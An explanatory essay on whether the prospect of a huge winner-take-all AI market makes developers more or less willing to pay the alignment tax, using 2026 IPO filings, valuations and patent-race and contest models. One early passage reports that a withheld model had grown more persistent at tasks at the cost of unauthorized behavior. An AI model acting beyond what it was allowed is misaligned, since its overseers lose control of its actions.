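# How the expectation of winner-take-all abundance changes AI developers' incentives for safety

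## What is an alignment tax, and why would the size of the prize affect who pays it?

Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are competing to build AI systems that can do most of the work people do, including scientific research. Some of their leaders and investors expect that the first company to succeed will capture a large part of a much bigger economy. The companies also spend money, computing power and time on making their systems safe. The resources spent this way are usually called the alignment tax, where "alignment" means getting an AI system to do what its developers intend. Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether the hope of such a large prize makes a company more or less willing to spend them.

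In the simplest case, a company that has finished a new model can release it now or spend three more months testing it while a rival catches up. *What's the short timeline plan?* is a post for people who write safety plans, about how AI companies should prepare for very capable systems. It describes a hypothetical company that will follow any such plan as long as the delay is no more than three months.

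OpenAI faced a version of this choice in September 2026, when it held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Associated Press). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behavior. Anthropic released a new model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on the same day (吕, 2026, *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai).

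### What safety costs

The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *alignment tax* defines the term as the additional cost of making AI aligned, relative to unaligned AI. In an early talk, *Current work in AI alignment*, Christiano (2020) discussed ways to reduce the tax through research, such as designing algorithms that are easier to align. Someone has to bear whatever part of the tax research doesn't remove. For a developer, that can mean spending more money, computing power or time, or accepting a less capable system.

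Alignment work requires money for researchers' salaries, outside testers and the people who grade a model's answers. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's safety team, calls this expense a development tax. He roughly guessed that for InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, the tax was 5 to 20 percent of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. Most of that expense did not depend on the model's size, so a company building a model ten times larger might spend a much smaller share of its budget on the same work. However, Leike expected companies to put bigger teams on bigger models.

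Computing power is harder to classify because the effect depends on where the safety team's chips come from. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its chips between serving customers, capability research (training stronger models) and safety research. The company loses revenue if the safety team's chips would otherwise have served customers, and slows down if they would have gone to capability research.

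In Gan's calibration, the company starts with 50 percent of its computing power in capability research and 5 percent in safety, and needs 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each percentage point of computing power taken from capability research adds about 0.11 months. Doubling the safety share to 10 percent by taking computing power only from capability research would therefore add a little over two weeks, while halving capability research would add about four months. These figures describe a hypothetical scenario and rest on Gan's assumption that quadrupling research computing power only doubles the pace of progress. If that assumption is roughly right, a company could give its safety researchers far more chips with less delay than a three-month pause would cause.

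The most obvious alignment tax is extra development time. Leike recalled that aligning GPT-3 took about nine months, and that OpenAI later cut this to about three by reusing data and code. Another is reduced capability, which customers notice, since a safer model may refuse legitimate requests or do worse at some tasks. Leike thought that even a 10 percent loss of this kind might be prohibitive, because customers who use a model through an API can easily switch suppliers. He pointed to OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was less widely adopted, though he warned that the products also differed in other ways.

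The alignment tax is sometimes negative. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to unaligned models of similar size, because a model trained to be helpful is easier to use. Developers have a commercial reason to do this kind of safety work. The difficult cases are tests, delays and restrictions that customers do not want.

Only two of these forms of alignment tax reduce a company's lead in a race: diverting computing power from capability research, and losing time or capability. Money spent on safety doesn't affect the lead unless it would otherwise have funded capability research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a similar distinction in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), writing that the company has at times given up "revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead".

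The difference between spending money on safety and spending time on it matters more as the expected prize grows. Investors who expect enormous profits can supply enormous sums, which makes a safety payroll easier to afford, but they cannot supply an extra three months. Amodei, quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In one scenario in Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), the leading company is two to nine months ahead and spends that time on safety work.

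### Winner-take-all, abundance and explosive growth

The prize is the value a developer expects from winning the race to advanced AI. Three separate beliefs can make it look large, and people who hold one often hold the others.

A market is winner-take-all when the first or best developer gets nearly all the value and the others get almost nothing. Such a market can be tiny, such as a town's single contract for collecting rubbish, which goes to one firm and leaves the other bidders with nothing. Gan uses the phrase a little differently, for a race in which the company that arrives first is almost sure to win. That describes how decisive the race is, meaning how reliably a lead turns into victory. A highly decisive race could still leave the runner-up with a good business.

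Abundance is a very large rise in total wealth from advanced AI, however that wealth is divided. Electricity made whole countries richer without giving one power company most of the gain. AI could do the same if many firms sold similar systems or if governments taxed the profits and spread them.

Explosive growth means economic growth many times faster than today's, with AI doing most work, including the research that produces further growth. An economy that grows by 3 percent a year doubles in about 23 years; at 30 percent it doubles in under three. Abundance does not require the faster rate, because a century of growth at 3 percent makes an economy about nineteen times larger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei lists much faster growth and "a world of abundance" as separate hopes. A company that expects both still can't infer from them how much of the new wealth it would own.

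### The payoff

A short formula shows where each belief enters a developer's decision:

**Expected payoff = S × [p × W + (1 − p) × L]**

Here S is the chance that no disaster happens, and p is the developer's chance of winning. W is the value of winning, and L is the value the developer keeps if a rival wins safely. Disaster counts as zero, so it needs no term.

In Gan's model, every company that survives keeps a business worth B, and the winner also receives a prize Π. Winning is therefore worth W = Π + B, and losing safely is worth L = B. In the main calibration, Π is three times B, so winning is worth four times as much as losing safely. Gan also discounts later payoffs.

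Disaster has a narrow meaning in these models. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) defines it as an event that permanently drives every firm's payoffs to zero, which excludes a lawsuit or scandal that ruins one company and helps its rivals. Zero is a reasonable floor for shareholders, who can lose no more than they invested, but it understates the loss for a founder who expects a disaster to kill people. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives ruin a negative value instead.

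Economists usually calculate S from a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that the disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. Gan's example is a hazard of 1 percent a month. Over a year the monthly hazards add up to 0.12, and the chance of getting through the year is e^(−0.12), or about 89 percent. The chance of disaster is about 11 percent, slightly less than 12 because the disaster can happen only once.

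More safety work raises S, but it lowers p if it delays the company or makes its AI less capable. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model the same trade-off. Firms split scarce resources between speed, which improves their chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but slows them down.

In a hypothetical example, releasing now gives a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster and a 60 percent chance of winning. Three more months of testing raise the chance of avoiding disaster to 95 percent and cut the chance of winning to 50 percent. W is 100.

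| Value if a rival wins safely (L) | Release now | Test for three months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.0 | 47.5 |
| 80 | 82.8 | 85.5 |

A company does better to release if L, its payoff from a rival's safe success, is zero, and better to test if L is 80. The two choices break even when L is about 57.

Delay does not automatically raise S. In Gan's model, some of the danger comes from training stronger systems and some from using existing ones. A pause in capability research stops only the danger from training. The danger from use continues, and it shrinks only as safety researchers learn more. If they learned nothing, slowing down would add exposure without adding protection. Amodei similarly thinks an industry pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling strong ones, whereas there is plenty to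 study in current models.

The company that tests for three months bears the whole tax, but every company gains from the higher S. *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a UChicago News account of the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, explains that catastrophe is bad for business. But it hurts every firm, whichever one causes it. A careful company therefore protects its rivals' prospects along with its own, and a careless rival can undo part of that protection.

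### Worth cutting corners for, or worth protecting

Many people first think that a huge prize is worth cutting corners for. In the example above, with L at zero, a ten-percentage-point better chance of winning is worth about $90 million if the prize is $1 billion. If the prize is $1 trillion, it is worth about $90 billion, more than any plausible bill for testing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) starts from this incentive to finish first by skimping on precautions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) states it more bluntly: "Those prepared to throw safety out the window may get to ASI first" (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people).

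A larger prize could just as plausibly make a company more careful, because one that expects to own part of a vastly richer world has more to lose from wrecking it. For a company with an even chance of winning, cutting the chance of disaster by five percentage points is worth $25 million when the prize is $1 billion and $25 billion when it is $1 trillion.

Some theory supports this second view. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance their capabilities while safety improves at a fixed rate, and the risk of disaster rises as capability gets further ahead of safety. When the disaster risk, the speed of safety progress and the firms' running income are low, the only equilibrium is racing, in which the firms develop at full speed. When all three are high, the only equilibrium is pacing, in which the firms limit capability to what safety can support.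 But firms in the model earn income as they operate, and a company with a profitable business to protect is in a different position from one whose fortune depends on arriving first.

So the size of the prize alone doesn't determine whether a company pays the alignment tax, because a bigger prize makes both the lead and survival more valuable. That depends on which term of the payoff changes. If the new wealth goes only to the winner, W rises while L stays the same, and a lead becomes more valuable relative to a rival's safe success. If the wealth spreads through the economy, L rises too, and the company has more to lose from a disaster even when it loses the race. Explosive growth could also change p, by turning a few months' delay into a much larger gap in capability, and could change how much a company minds waiting for its reward.

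## How much do AI developers expect to win, and is the market really winner-take-all?

SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, first sold shares to the public in June 2026. In its prospectus, it estimated its potential market at $28.5 trillion, which it called "the largest actionable total addressable market in human history". According to Fortune (2026), the company assigned $26.5 trillion of this to AI, including $22.7 trillion for "enterprise applications", meaning AI that does work for businesses. The rest was $1.6 trillion for internet and mobile connections and $370 billion for space.

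Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX conquered the stars, now eyes bigger opportunity in AI* (2026) defines a total addressable market as the maximum revenue a company could earn, so the figure is not a sales forecast. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) cautions investors against relying too heavily on it. One of the risk factors warns that the estimates of the market, and of "our ability to capture such markets", may be wrong.

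Anthropic seems to have a similar number in mind. In August 2026 the company was likely to tell investors that its market was worth more than $30 trillion, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Dina (2026) in *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more*. Anthropic's revenue from July to September that year was about $17 billion, and four such quarters would come to about 0.2 percent of that market.

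### What the companies have claimed

The claim that the market will be enormous is easy to confuse with the claims that one firm will take most of it and that an early lead will last. Figures like SpaceX's $28.5 trillion support only the first claim, because a market of that size could have one seller or many.

In a 2023 pitch deck that TechCrunch reported on, Anthropic told investors that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later cycles. It also expected these models to begin automating large parts of the economy. But the deck referred to "companies", in the plural. A few firms that nobody else can catch would still compete with each other, and the second-place firm could have a very good business.

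When OpenAI still capped its investors' returns, it warned them that it might be difficult to know what role money would play in a world after AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do). If money matters much less after AGI, so does a company's share of it. The warning is about abundance, and it gives no reason to think that a single firm would end up with everything. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came closer to that idea in 2019, when he said that a successful OpenAI could maybe capture "the light cone of all future value in the universe". He offered this as a reason for capping investors' returns.

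Anthropic set out its more recent position in the prospectus it filed in October 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. On this reading, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this, but it could believe that without expecting to own the whole market if it succeeds.

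The public evidence is strong that developers expect an enormous market, weaker that they expect early leads to last, and weakest that they expect one firm to take nearly everything. They may say more in private. In *The AGI Windfall Mirage*, Graylin (2026) writes that many heads of AI labs and their investors believe the first lab to reach AGI will capture a windfall roughly equal to the world's white-collar wages, about $30 trillion a year, but that most discuss this only with friends. Graylin has worked in the technology industry for 35 years and may well have heard such conversations, but nobody else can check them.

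### What investors have paid

Share prices are a second kind of evidence, because investors lose money if they are wrong. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion*, 2026). The shares closed their first day of trading 17 percent above that price (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

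This valuation is huge, but small next to what a winner-take-all market would imply. Suppose one company took the whole $30 trillion a year and kept a fifth of it as profit, and investors valued it at 20 times that profit. It would be worth $120 trillion. Even a one-in-ten chance of that outcome, ten years away and discounted at 10 percent a year, would be worth about $4.6 trillion today, three times Anthropic's valuation. Anthropic's investors must have expected a smaller market, a smaller share of it, lower profits or worse odds, but the valuation alone can't show which.

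Comparing rivals' valuations also can't show whether investors expect a winner-take-all market, because a company's value today includes its chance of winning. In May 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, while OpenAI's last valuation was $852 billion, or 88 percent as much. Valuations this close don't require investors to expect the runner-up to do nearly as well as the winner. If two companies have even odds of a $2 trillion prize and the loser gets nothing, each is worth $1 trillion, the same as if both were certain to end up with $1 trillion. The two cases would differ in how one company's price moves on news that the other has pulled ahead. In a winner-take-all market, it should fall sharply.

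There is a little evidence that the market is winner-take-all. Garfinkle (2026), in *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first*, noted reports that demand for privately traded OpenAI shares was weaker than demand for Anthropic's, and speculation that an early Anthropic listing could reduce interest in OpenAI. However, OpenAI's finances also looked weaker, which would lower demand for its shares even if the market were not winner-take-all.

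### Why a lead might last

The main argument for a lasting lead is that AI can speed up AI research. A company with the best model can use it to build the next one sooner, then repeat the process with the new model. According to SmarterX's summary of Anthropic's article *When AI builds itself*, Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merges into its own software, and the company's engineers produced about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Research progress has probably increased by much less than that, because researchers also need ideas and the computing power to test them.

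Faster research increases a company's lead in capability but not its lead in time. Suppose company B is three months behind company A, and each doubles its research speed when its AI reaches a certain level. A reaches that level first and works at double speed for three months before B catches up to it. By then, A's lead in capability has grown from three months of progress at the old pace to six. But B is now just as fast, so it reaches every later level three months after A did. If both companies keep speeding up in the same way, the gap in capability keeps growing while the gap in time stays at three months.

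Whether B can still compete depends on what A can do in those three months. B survives if A can only sell a better product for a while. But a short lead could become permanent if A can sign up most of the large customers, buy the chips B needs, or design something B can't copy. This is why the speed of AI progress matters so much to people who expect a single winner. A three-month lead has not been enough to shut out a rival so far, but it might be if AI progressed as much in three months as it now does in three years.

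Computing power could also make a lead last. A leading company earns more and raises money more easily, which lets it buy more chips and train better models. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic’s First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) argues that whichever of the two companies lists on the stock market first gets an immediate advantage in securing chips, data centers and staff. Anthropic listed first. By late October, OpenAI's listing was "now expected next year", according to the technology analyst Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

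Computing power costs enough to keep most newcomers out. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy it at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion in cash. But those commitments also make a leader fragile, because it has to keep growing to pay for them. A leader also has less control over its lead if it rents its chips from rivals than if it owns them. Anthropic gets much of its computing power from businesses that are both its customers and its competitors, according to a Register article quoted in Tsai's *Anthropic S-1* (2026), and Graylin says these include SpaceX.

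The third mechanism is data from users. People who use a model all day show its developer where it fails, and the developer can train the next model to avoid those failures. Search engines improved similarly. It is unclear how much this helps in AI, because many business customers don't want a supplier to keep their data. Mowshowitz mentions data retention problems with Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, among the reasons for the company's difficulties in the summer of 2026.

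*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes an extreme possibility, not a forecast, in which a few firms control a large part of the world's "cognitive labor force". This could happen because AI is useful in almost every industry and a company can sell it anywhere in the world without building local factories. Governments that want growth and fear foreign rivals might also exempt AI companies from ordinary rules, which would help these companies buy up firms in energy, logistics and other sectors. The scenario depends on advanced AI continuing to need a lot of capital and secret knowledge. If rivals can catch up with the best models easily and cheaply, a few firms could not gain control in this way.

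### Why it might not

Rivals can catch up in several ways. Researchers change jobs and take what they know with them. A competitor can also train its own model on a better model's answers, which is called distillation and costs much less than working out independently how to produce them. In the example above, B stays three months behind only if it has to repeat all of A's work, and copying lets it skip some of that work.

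Open-weight models put more pressure on the leaders. Developers of these models publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone with suitable computers can run it without paying them. Graylin argues that, with training costs a tenth of American labs', Chinese labs can give their models away and still make a profit, and that their strategy is to make AI a cheap commodity. He compares the best American models to supercars in a world that mostly needs buses and mopeds.

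The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, so a customer can often find a free model that is good enough for a task AI learned to do last year. The leader can therefore charge a high price only for the newest abilities, which limits the prize as long as progress is steady. If AI research speeds up a great deal, a lag of the same number of months would mean a much larger gap in ability, and customers might pay a lot for the leading model.

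Customers can also leave. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, written the day after the company filed its first draft prospectus in June 2026, reports that some businesses were already questioning what they spent on AI and looking at cheaper models. Graylin attributes part of Anthropic's growth that spring to subscribers who left OpenAI in protest at its contract with the Pentagon.

Axios also thinks AI is "unlikely to be a winner-take-all market", because most institutional investors will buy shares in all the big AI companies. This is a good reason to expect several companies to find funding, but it isn't evidence about whether several will find customers.

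Finally, governments can take some of the prize or give it to someone else. In February 2026, as Graylin recounts, the US government labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and moved defense work to OpenAI. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a national wealth fund that would receive half the shares of the big AI companies, and Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed a tax on data centers. A developer who expects policies like Sanders's should expect to keep less of any winnings. But governments can also protect a leader. In Carvalho's scenario, they partner with the largest AI firms for national security, which makes those firms harder to challenge.

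### The record in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI lost the lead it had after launching ChatGPT in 2022, which shows that an early lead does not always last. In December 2025, when Anthropic's most recent valuation was $183 billion, Amodei told Fortune that Anthropic's revenue passing OpenAI's within a year was "maybe even the most likely world." In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, which put it above OpenAI for the first time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026).

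Anthropic's revenue grew even faster than its valuation. Its run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025, according to Graylin, to $47 billion in May 2026, according to Garfinkle. The company reported $16.3 billion of revenue for the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier.

Anthropic's own lead then began to look less secure. Mowshowitz writes that users disliked several of its new models that summer, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from more than 100 percent in the second quarter to about 45 percent in the third, though Mowshowitz expected it to pick up again in the fourth. Parekh compares the two companies to Coke and Pepsi and writes that Anthropic has become the Coke "for now".

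These changes are evidence against a lasting lead for any one company, at least at the current pace of progress, but they are weaker evidence against the 2023 pitch deck. At the end of 2026 the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which were all among the leaders in 2023. Other companies have come close but have not overtaken them. The deck was also about the cycles after 2025 and 2026, which have barely begun.

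More importantly, nearly all of this record comes from a period when people still did most of the thinking in AI research. If AI takes over that work, the gaps between companies could widen as they haven't before, or copying could also speed up and keep the companies close. Two years in which the lead changed hands don't show which will happen, so someone could accept every fact in this section and still expect automated research to produce a single winner.

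### Who would keep the gains

Graylin mainly argues that the first lab to reach AGI would not keep most of the value it created, even if the technology worked as well as its builders hope. He starts with SpaceX's figure of $22.7 trillion for enterprise applications. The world spends only $5 to 6 trillion a year on software and information technology, so the remaining $17 trillion, roughly, must come from wages that businesses would no longer pay.

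But how much of the wages saved by AI goes to developers depends on competition. Suppose a task costs a company $100 in wages, and AI can do it for $5 in computing costs. A developer with no competitors could charge nearly $100. If two developers have equally good models, each has a reason to undercut the other, and the price falls toward $5. The economy saves $95 either way, but a developer with no competitors keeps almost all of it, while competition between developers passes almost all of it to the customer. If the customer also has competitors, it will have to cut its own prices, and the savings will reach consumers. In Graylin's example, if AI lets bakers make ten times as much bread, the price of a $4 loaf falls toward 40 cents.

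This seems right about what competition does, but it assumes that there will be competition, and Graylin's evidence for that is mixed. He cites a Stanford study he co-wrote of 51 businesses using AI. It found that success depended on how each business was organized, not on which model it used, and that the median productivity gain was 71 percent where the AI worked largely by itself and asked people for help only when necessary. This suggests that customers gain a lot and that one good model can often replace another. The study doesn't show how the gains were divided between customers and developers, which would require comparing what the businesses saved with what they paid.

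His historical example is Cisco, which sold the equipment that the early internet ran on. It became the world's most valuable company in March 2000, at about $555 billion. Its shares then lost more than 85 percent of their value and did not return to their peak until December 2025, even though the internet grew as its supporters had predicted and Cisco's revenue kept growing. Its shareholders lost money because they had paid too much, which can happen to a monopoly as easily as to a company with many rivals.

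Anthropic's accounts don't closely match those of either a monopoly or a commodity business. The company made an operating profit of about 10 percent of revenue in the first half of 2026, by its own adjusted measure. That is probably much less than a firm could earn if it could charge whatever it liked, but a firm selling a pure commodity would struggle to make any profit while growing its revenue more than tenfold in a year. The margin could still rise or fall a lot, since Anthropic is spending heavily to grow.

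If Graylin is right, the economy could become several times richer while AI developers earned only ordinary profits, and coming first would be worth little more than coming second.

### What developers believe

A developer's choices depend on what its leaders expect, whether or not they are right. At some companies, those leaders are a very small group. Elon Musk will be able to decide any matter that SpaceX puts to its shareholders. Anthropic's seven founders together hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), though an independent trust can appoint a majority of the board. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic is legally required to weigh its shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's benefit.

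AI companies' leaders may expect much faster growth than their staff do. Musk has said that AI will make the US economy ten times larger in a decade, which would take growth of about 26 percent a year. Graylin contrasts this with an April 2026 survey by Karger and colleagues, in which the median forecast among people working at the leading AI companies was growth of about 2.5 percent a year until 2030. Graylin suspects that executives tailor their story to investors, which is plausible for a company about to sell shares. Or the executives may mean what they say, and people who run AI companies may be unusually optimistic about AI.

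A company that wrongly believes the market is winner-take-all may release a model too soon. In the earlier example, a company can release a model now or test it for three more months, and winning is worth 100. If its leaders believe that the loser gets nothing, they will release now. But if the loser would in fact keep a business worth 80 as long as there is no disaster, testing would have been the better choice. Releasing now would leave the company a little under 3 worse off and double everyone's chance of disaster, from 5 percent to 10 percent.

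## What do patent-race and contest theories say a bigger prize does?

Economists' usual example of winner-take-all competition has long been the patent race, in which several firms spend money trying to make the same invention. The first to succeed gets the patent and its profits, and the others lose what they spent. Reinganum (1989), in *The timing of innovation*, surveyed the basic models, in which the firms are identical and the losers get nothing from the winner's discovery.

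A bigger prize generally leads firms in these models to spend more and finish sooner. Most of the models leave out how carefully firms work, so the prize's effect on care is harder to determine from them.

### Patent races

In *Market Structure and Innovation*, Loury (1979) assumed that each firm pays once, at the start, for a given chance of success per month. Beyond some point, each extra dollar adds less to that chance. A firm's probability of winning is its monthly chance divided by the sum of all firms' monthly chances.

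When another firm joins the race, each of the others invests less, because its chance of winning falls and it can't recover the money it spends, win or lose. The invention still tends to arrive earlier, because more firms are working on it.

Lee and Wilde's 1980 reply, *Market Structure and Innovation*, changed the cost assumption and got the opposite result. Their firms pay a running cost every month until one succeeds. A firm with no rivals will get the prize eventually, so it can work slowly. When there are rivals, each month of delay risks losing the prize, so each firm spends more per month as rivals are added.

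For example, suppose the prize is $100 million, firms ignore interest, and a firm has to quadruple its spending to double its monthly chance of success. With Loury's up-front costs, two firms would invest $12.5 million each, and five would invest $8 million each. With Lee and Wilde's running costs, if $1 million a month buys a 3 percent monthly chance of success, two firms would spend $1 million a month each, and five would spend about $1.8 million each. But the race would last about 5 months on average with five firms, compared with 17 months with two, so each firm would spend a total of about $9 million instead of $17 million. More rivals therefore make each firm in Lee and Wilde's model work faster, but not necessarily spend more overall.

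AI companies pay both kinds of cost. Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power are closer to Loury's up-front payment, because the company owes the money even if a rival gets ahead. Salaries are closer to a running cost.

A larger prize leads both firms to spend more in both versions of the example. If the prize doubles to $200 million, firms with up-front costs double their investment to $25 million each. Firms with running costs each raise their spending from $1 million to $4 million a month, which increases their monthly chance of success from 3 to 6 percent. The race takes about 8 months instead of 17, but neither firm is any more likely to win.

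### How rivals spend the prize away

Loury's race becomes a simpler game if firms ignore interest and each firm's monthly chance is proportional to its spending. Economists call this game a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock. It works like a raffle in which every dollar buys one ticket. If the prize is V, a player who spends x while the others spend X in total has an expected profit of:

**V × x / (x + X) − x**

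One more dollar raises the player's expected winnings by VX / (x + X)², so the player keeps spending until that amount falls to one dollar. If all n players are identical, then X is (n − 1)x and the total is nx. Putting these into the condition gives each player's spending:

**x = (n − 1)V / n²**

With a prize of 100, each player spends 25 in a two-player contest and 16 in a five-player contest. The five players spend 80 in total, so each expects a profit of 4.

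In an all-pay auction, the highest spender wins for certain and everyone still pays. When two players compete for a prize worth 100, neither can settle on a fixed amount. A player who knew that a rival would spend 40 could win by spending 41, and the rival would then prefer 42. Near 100 it would be better to spend nothing, but then the other player could win by spending 1. In equilibrium, each player therefore chooses at random, with every amount from 0 to 100 equally likely. A player who spends 30 wins 30 percent of the time, so the expected winnings equal the 30 spent. Each player spends 50 on average, so their combined spending averages 100, the full value of the prize.

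| Players | Tullock contest: each | Tullock contest: total | All-pay auction: each, on average | All-pay auction: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 10 | 100 |

A small lead in spending slightly improves a player's odds in a Tullock contest, but it wins an all-pay auction outright. An AI race, which Gan also models as a contest, probably lies somewhere in between, because extra computing power improves a company's chance of having the best model without guaranteeing it.

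Spending in a Tullock contest depends on the gap between the payoffs for winning and losing. If the winner receives V and every loser receives L, each of the n players spends (n − 1)(V − L) / n². Two players competing for 100, with 80 for the loser, spend only 5 each. They would spend the same if winning were worth 1,000 and losing 980, so a much richer world would not by itself make them compete harder.

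In these models, firms spend only to finish sooner or improve their odds of winning. A firm would spend nothing on safety, whatever the size of the prize, because its payoff doesn't depend on safety. The results therefore can't show that a bigger prize makes a firm less careful. Extra effort reduces care only if it takes time or computing power away from safety work.

### Riskier research

Some economists have modeled which projects firms choose as well as how much they spend. In Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, two firms look for the same kind of invention and only the better result is useful. The firm with the better result earns its full value, and the other earns nothing. Both spend more than is efficient, because each gains a great deal from being the winner even though it makes no difference to society which firm wins.

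Dasgupta and Maskin also found that the firms often choose projects that are too risky. In their example, each firm starts with a project whose result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 4 and 5. One firm can switch to a project whose result is spread evenly between 3 and 6. Both projects have an average result of 4.5 and give the firm a one-half chance of winning. But the firm's winning results are better on average with the riskier project, and its worse losses don't reduce its earnings, because a firm earns nothing whether it loses narrowly or badly. If the winner earns the value of its result, switching raises the firm's expected earnings from 2.33 to 2.61.

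Society gains too, because the better of the two results improves from 4.67 to 4.89 on average. But the firm gains 0.28 and society only 0.22, because the rival earns less. If the riskier project cost an extra 0.25, the firm would still choose it, and society would be worse off.

The result depends on better outcomes not becoming rarer too quickly. Dasgupta and Maskin's condition is that 1 + x f′(x) / f(x) is greater than zero, where f(x) is the probability density of an outcome of quality x.

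Other models give less uniform answers. *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development* (Bhattacharya and Mookherjee, 1986) finds that the gap between the risk firms choose and the risk society would prefer depends on risk aversion and on how skewed the distribution of discovery dates is. In *Is the market biased against risky R&D?*, de Meza and Klette (1986) find that if the distribution is symmetric, a winner-take-all race is never safer than society would like and may be riskier. Overall, the theory suggests that firms in such races tend to take too much risk, but not always.

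Competition can also reduce effort when the players choose their level of risk. Hvide's *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking* (2002) models workers who compete for a prize and decide both how hard to work and how much risk to take. In the only equilibrium, they take too much risk and work too little, because hard work matters less when the outcome depends mostly on luck.

Suppose the prize is 100 and luck can put either worker up to 50 points ahead, with every gap equally likely. One more point of effort adds one percentage point to a worker's chance of winning, which raises their expected winnings by 1. If the workers gamble more, so that luck can put either of them up to 500 points ahead, the same effort adds only a tenth of a percentage point and raises expected winnings by 0.1. The prize would have to rise to 1,000 to restore the original incentive to work.

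Payment by rank causes this gambling, and even a small prize would produce it if workers gave up nothing by gambling. Hvide proposes giving the top prize to the worker with the most moderate output, which can restore hard work and low risk. An employer could put this rule in a contract, but no one sets the prize for AI companies in the same way.

Risk in these models means a wide spread of possible results, and a bad result hurts only the firm that gets it. An AI company takes this kind of risk when it bets on an untried training method that may fail. Skipping a safety test is a different kind of risk because other people may bear most of the harm.

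### Leaders and laggards

Firms that are behind have more reason to gamble. Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance*, models an infinitely long race in which, under some conditions, the leader chooses the safe technology and the laggard the risky one. A team losing by one goal near the end of a match pushes its defenders forward for the same reason, since losing by two goals is little worse than losing by one.

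The theory is less reassuring when competitors are close together, as AI companies often are. In Cabral and Anderson's (2004) *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, two players continuously choose how variable to make the gap between them. Patient players take risks when they are far enough behind and play safe when they are far enough ahead. But under a simple condition, both take risks when neither is far ahead, and one of them soon becomes dominant. The leading American AI companies are usually only a few months apart, which may be too close for any of them to play safe.

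Some evidence for this comes from finance, where fund managers compete for the best annual returns. *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (2024) predicts that every manager starts by taking as much risk as possible. In the final period, only the leader reduces risk, and only if the lead is large enough. Data on mutual funds support this prediction. But unlike fund managers, who can see their rank and know when the year ends, AI companies have only a rough idea of who is ahead and no agreed finishing date, so a leader may not know when its lead is safe.

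A larger prize has no obvious effect on who gambles. A company that is certain to lose if it plays safe will prefer any free gamble that might win, whatever the size of the prize. Prize size matters more when the gamble costs money. A company that is behind might refuse to spend $1 billion on a one-in-ten chance of winning $5 billion, but it would spend that much for the same chance at $100 billion.

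### Releasing work too early

*Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2017) describes a problem closer to that of a developer deciding how long to test a finished model. In the paper's model, two researchers have breakthroughs in private, and each decides how long to develop the work before publishing. Waiting improves the work, but the other researcher may publish first and take the credit.

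In a simplified version, the size of the prize does not change whether a researcher should wait. Suppose one more month of work makes a result 5 percent more valuable, and a rival has a 3 percent chance each month of publishing first, which would leave the researcher with nothing. Waiting is worthwhile because the gain is larger than the expected loss. If the result is worth ten times as much, waiting is still worthwhile, because the gain and the expected loss are both ten times larger.

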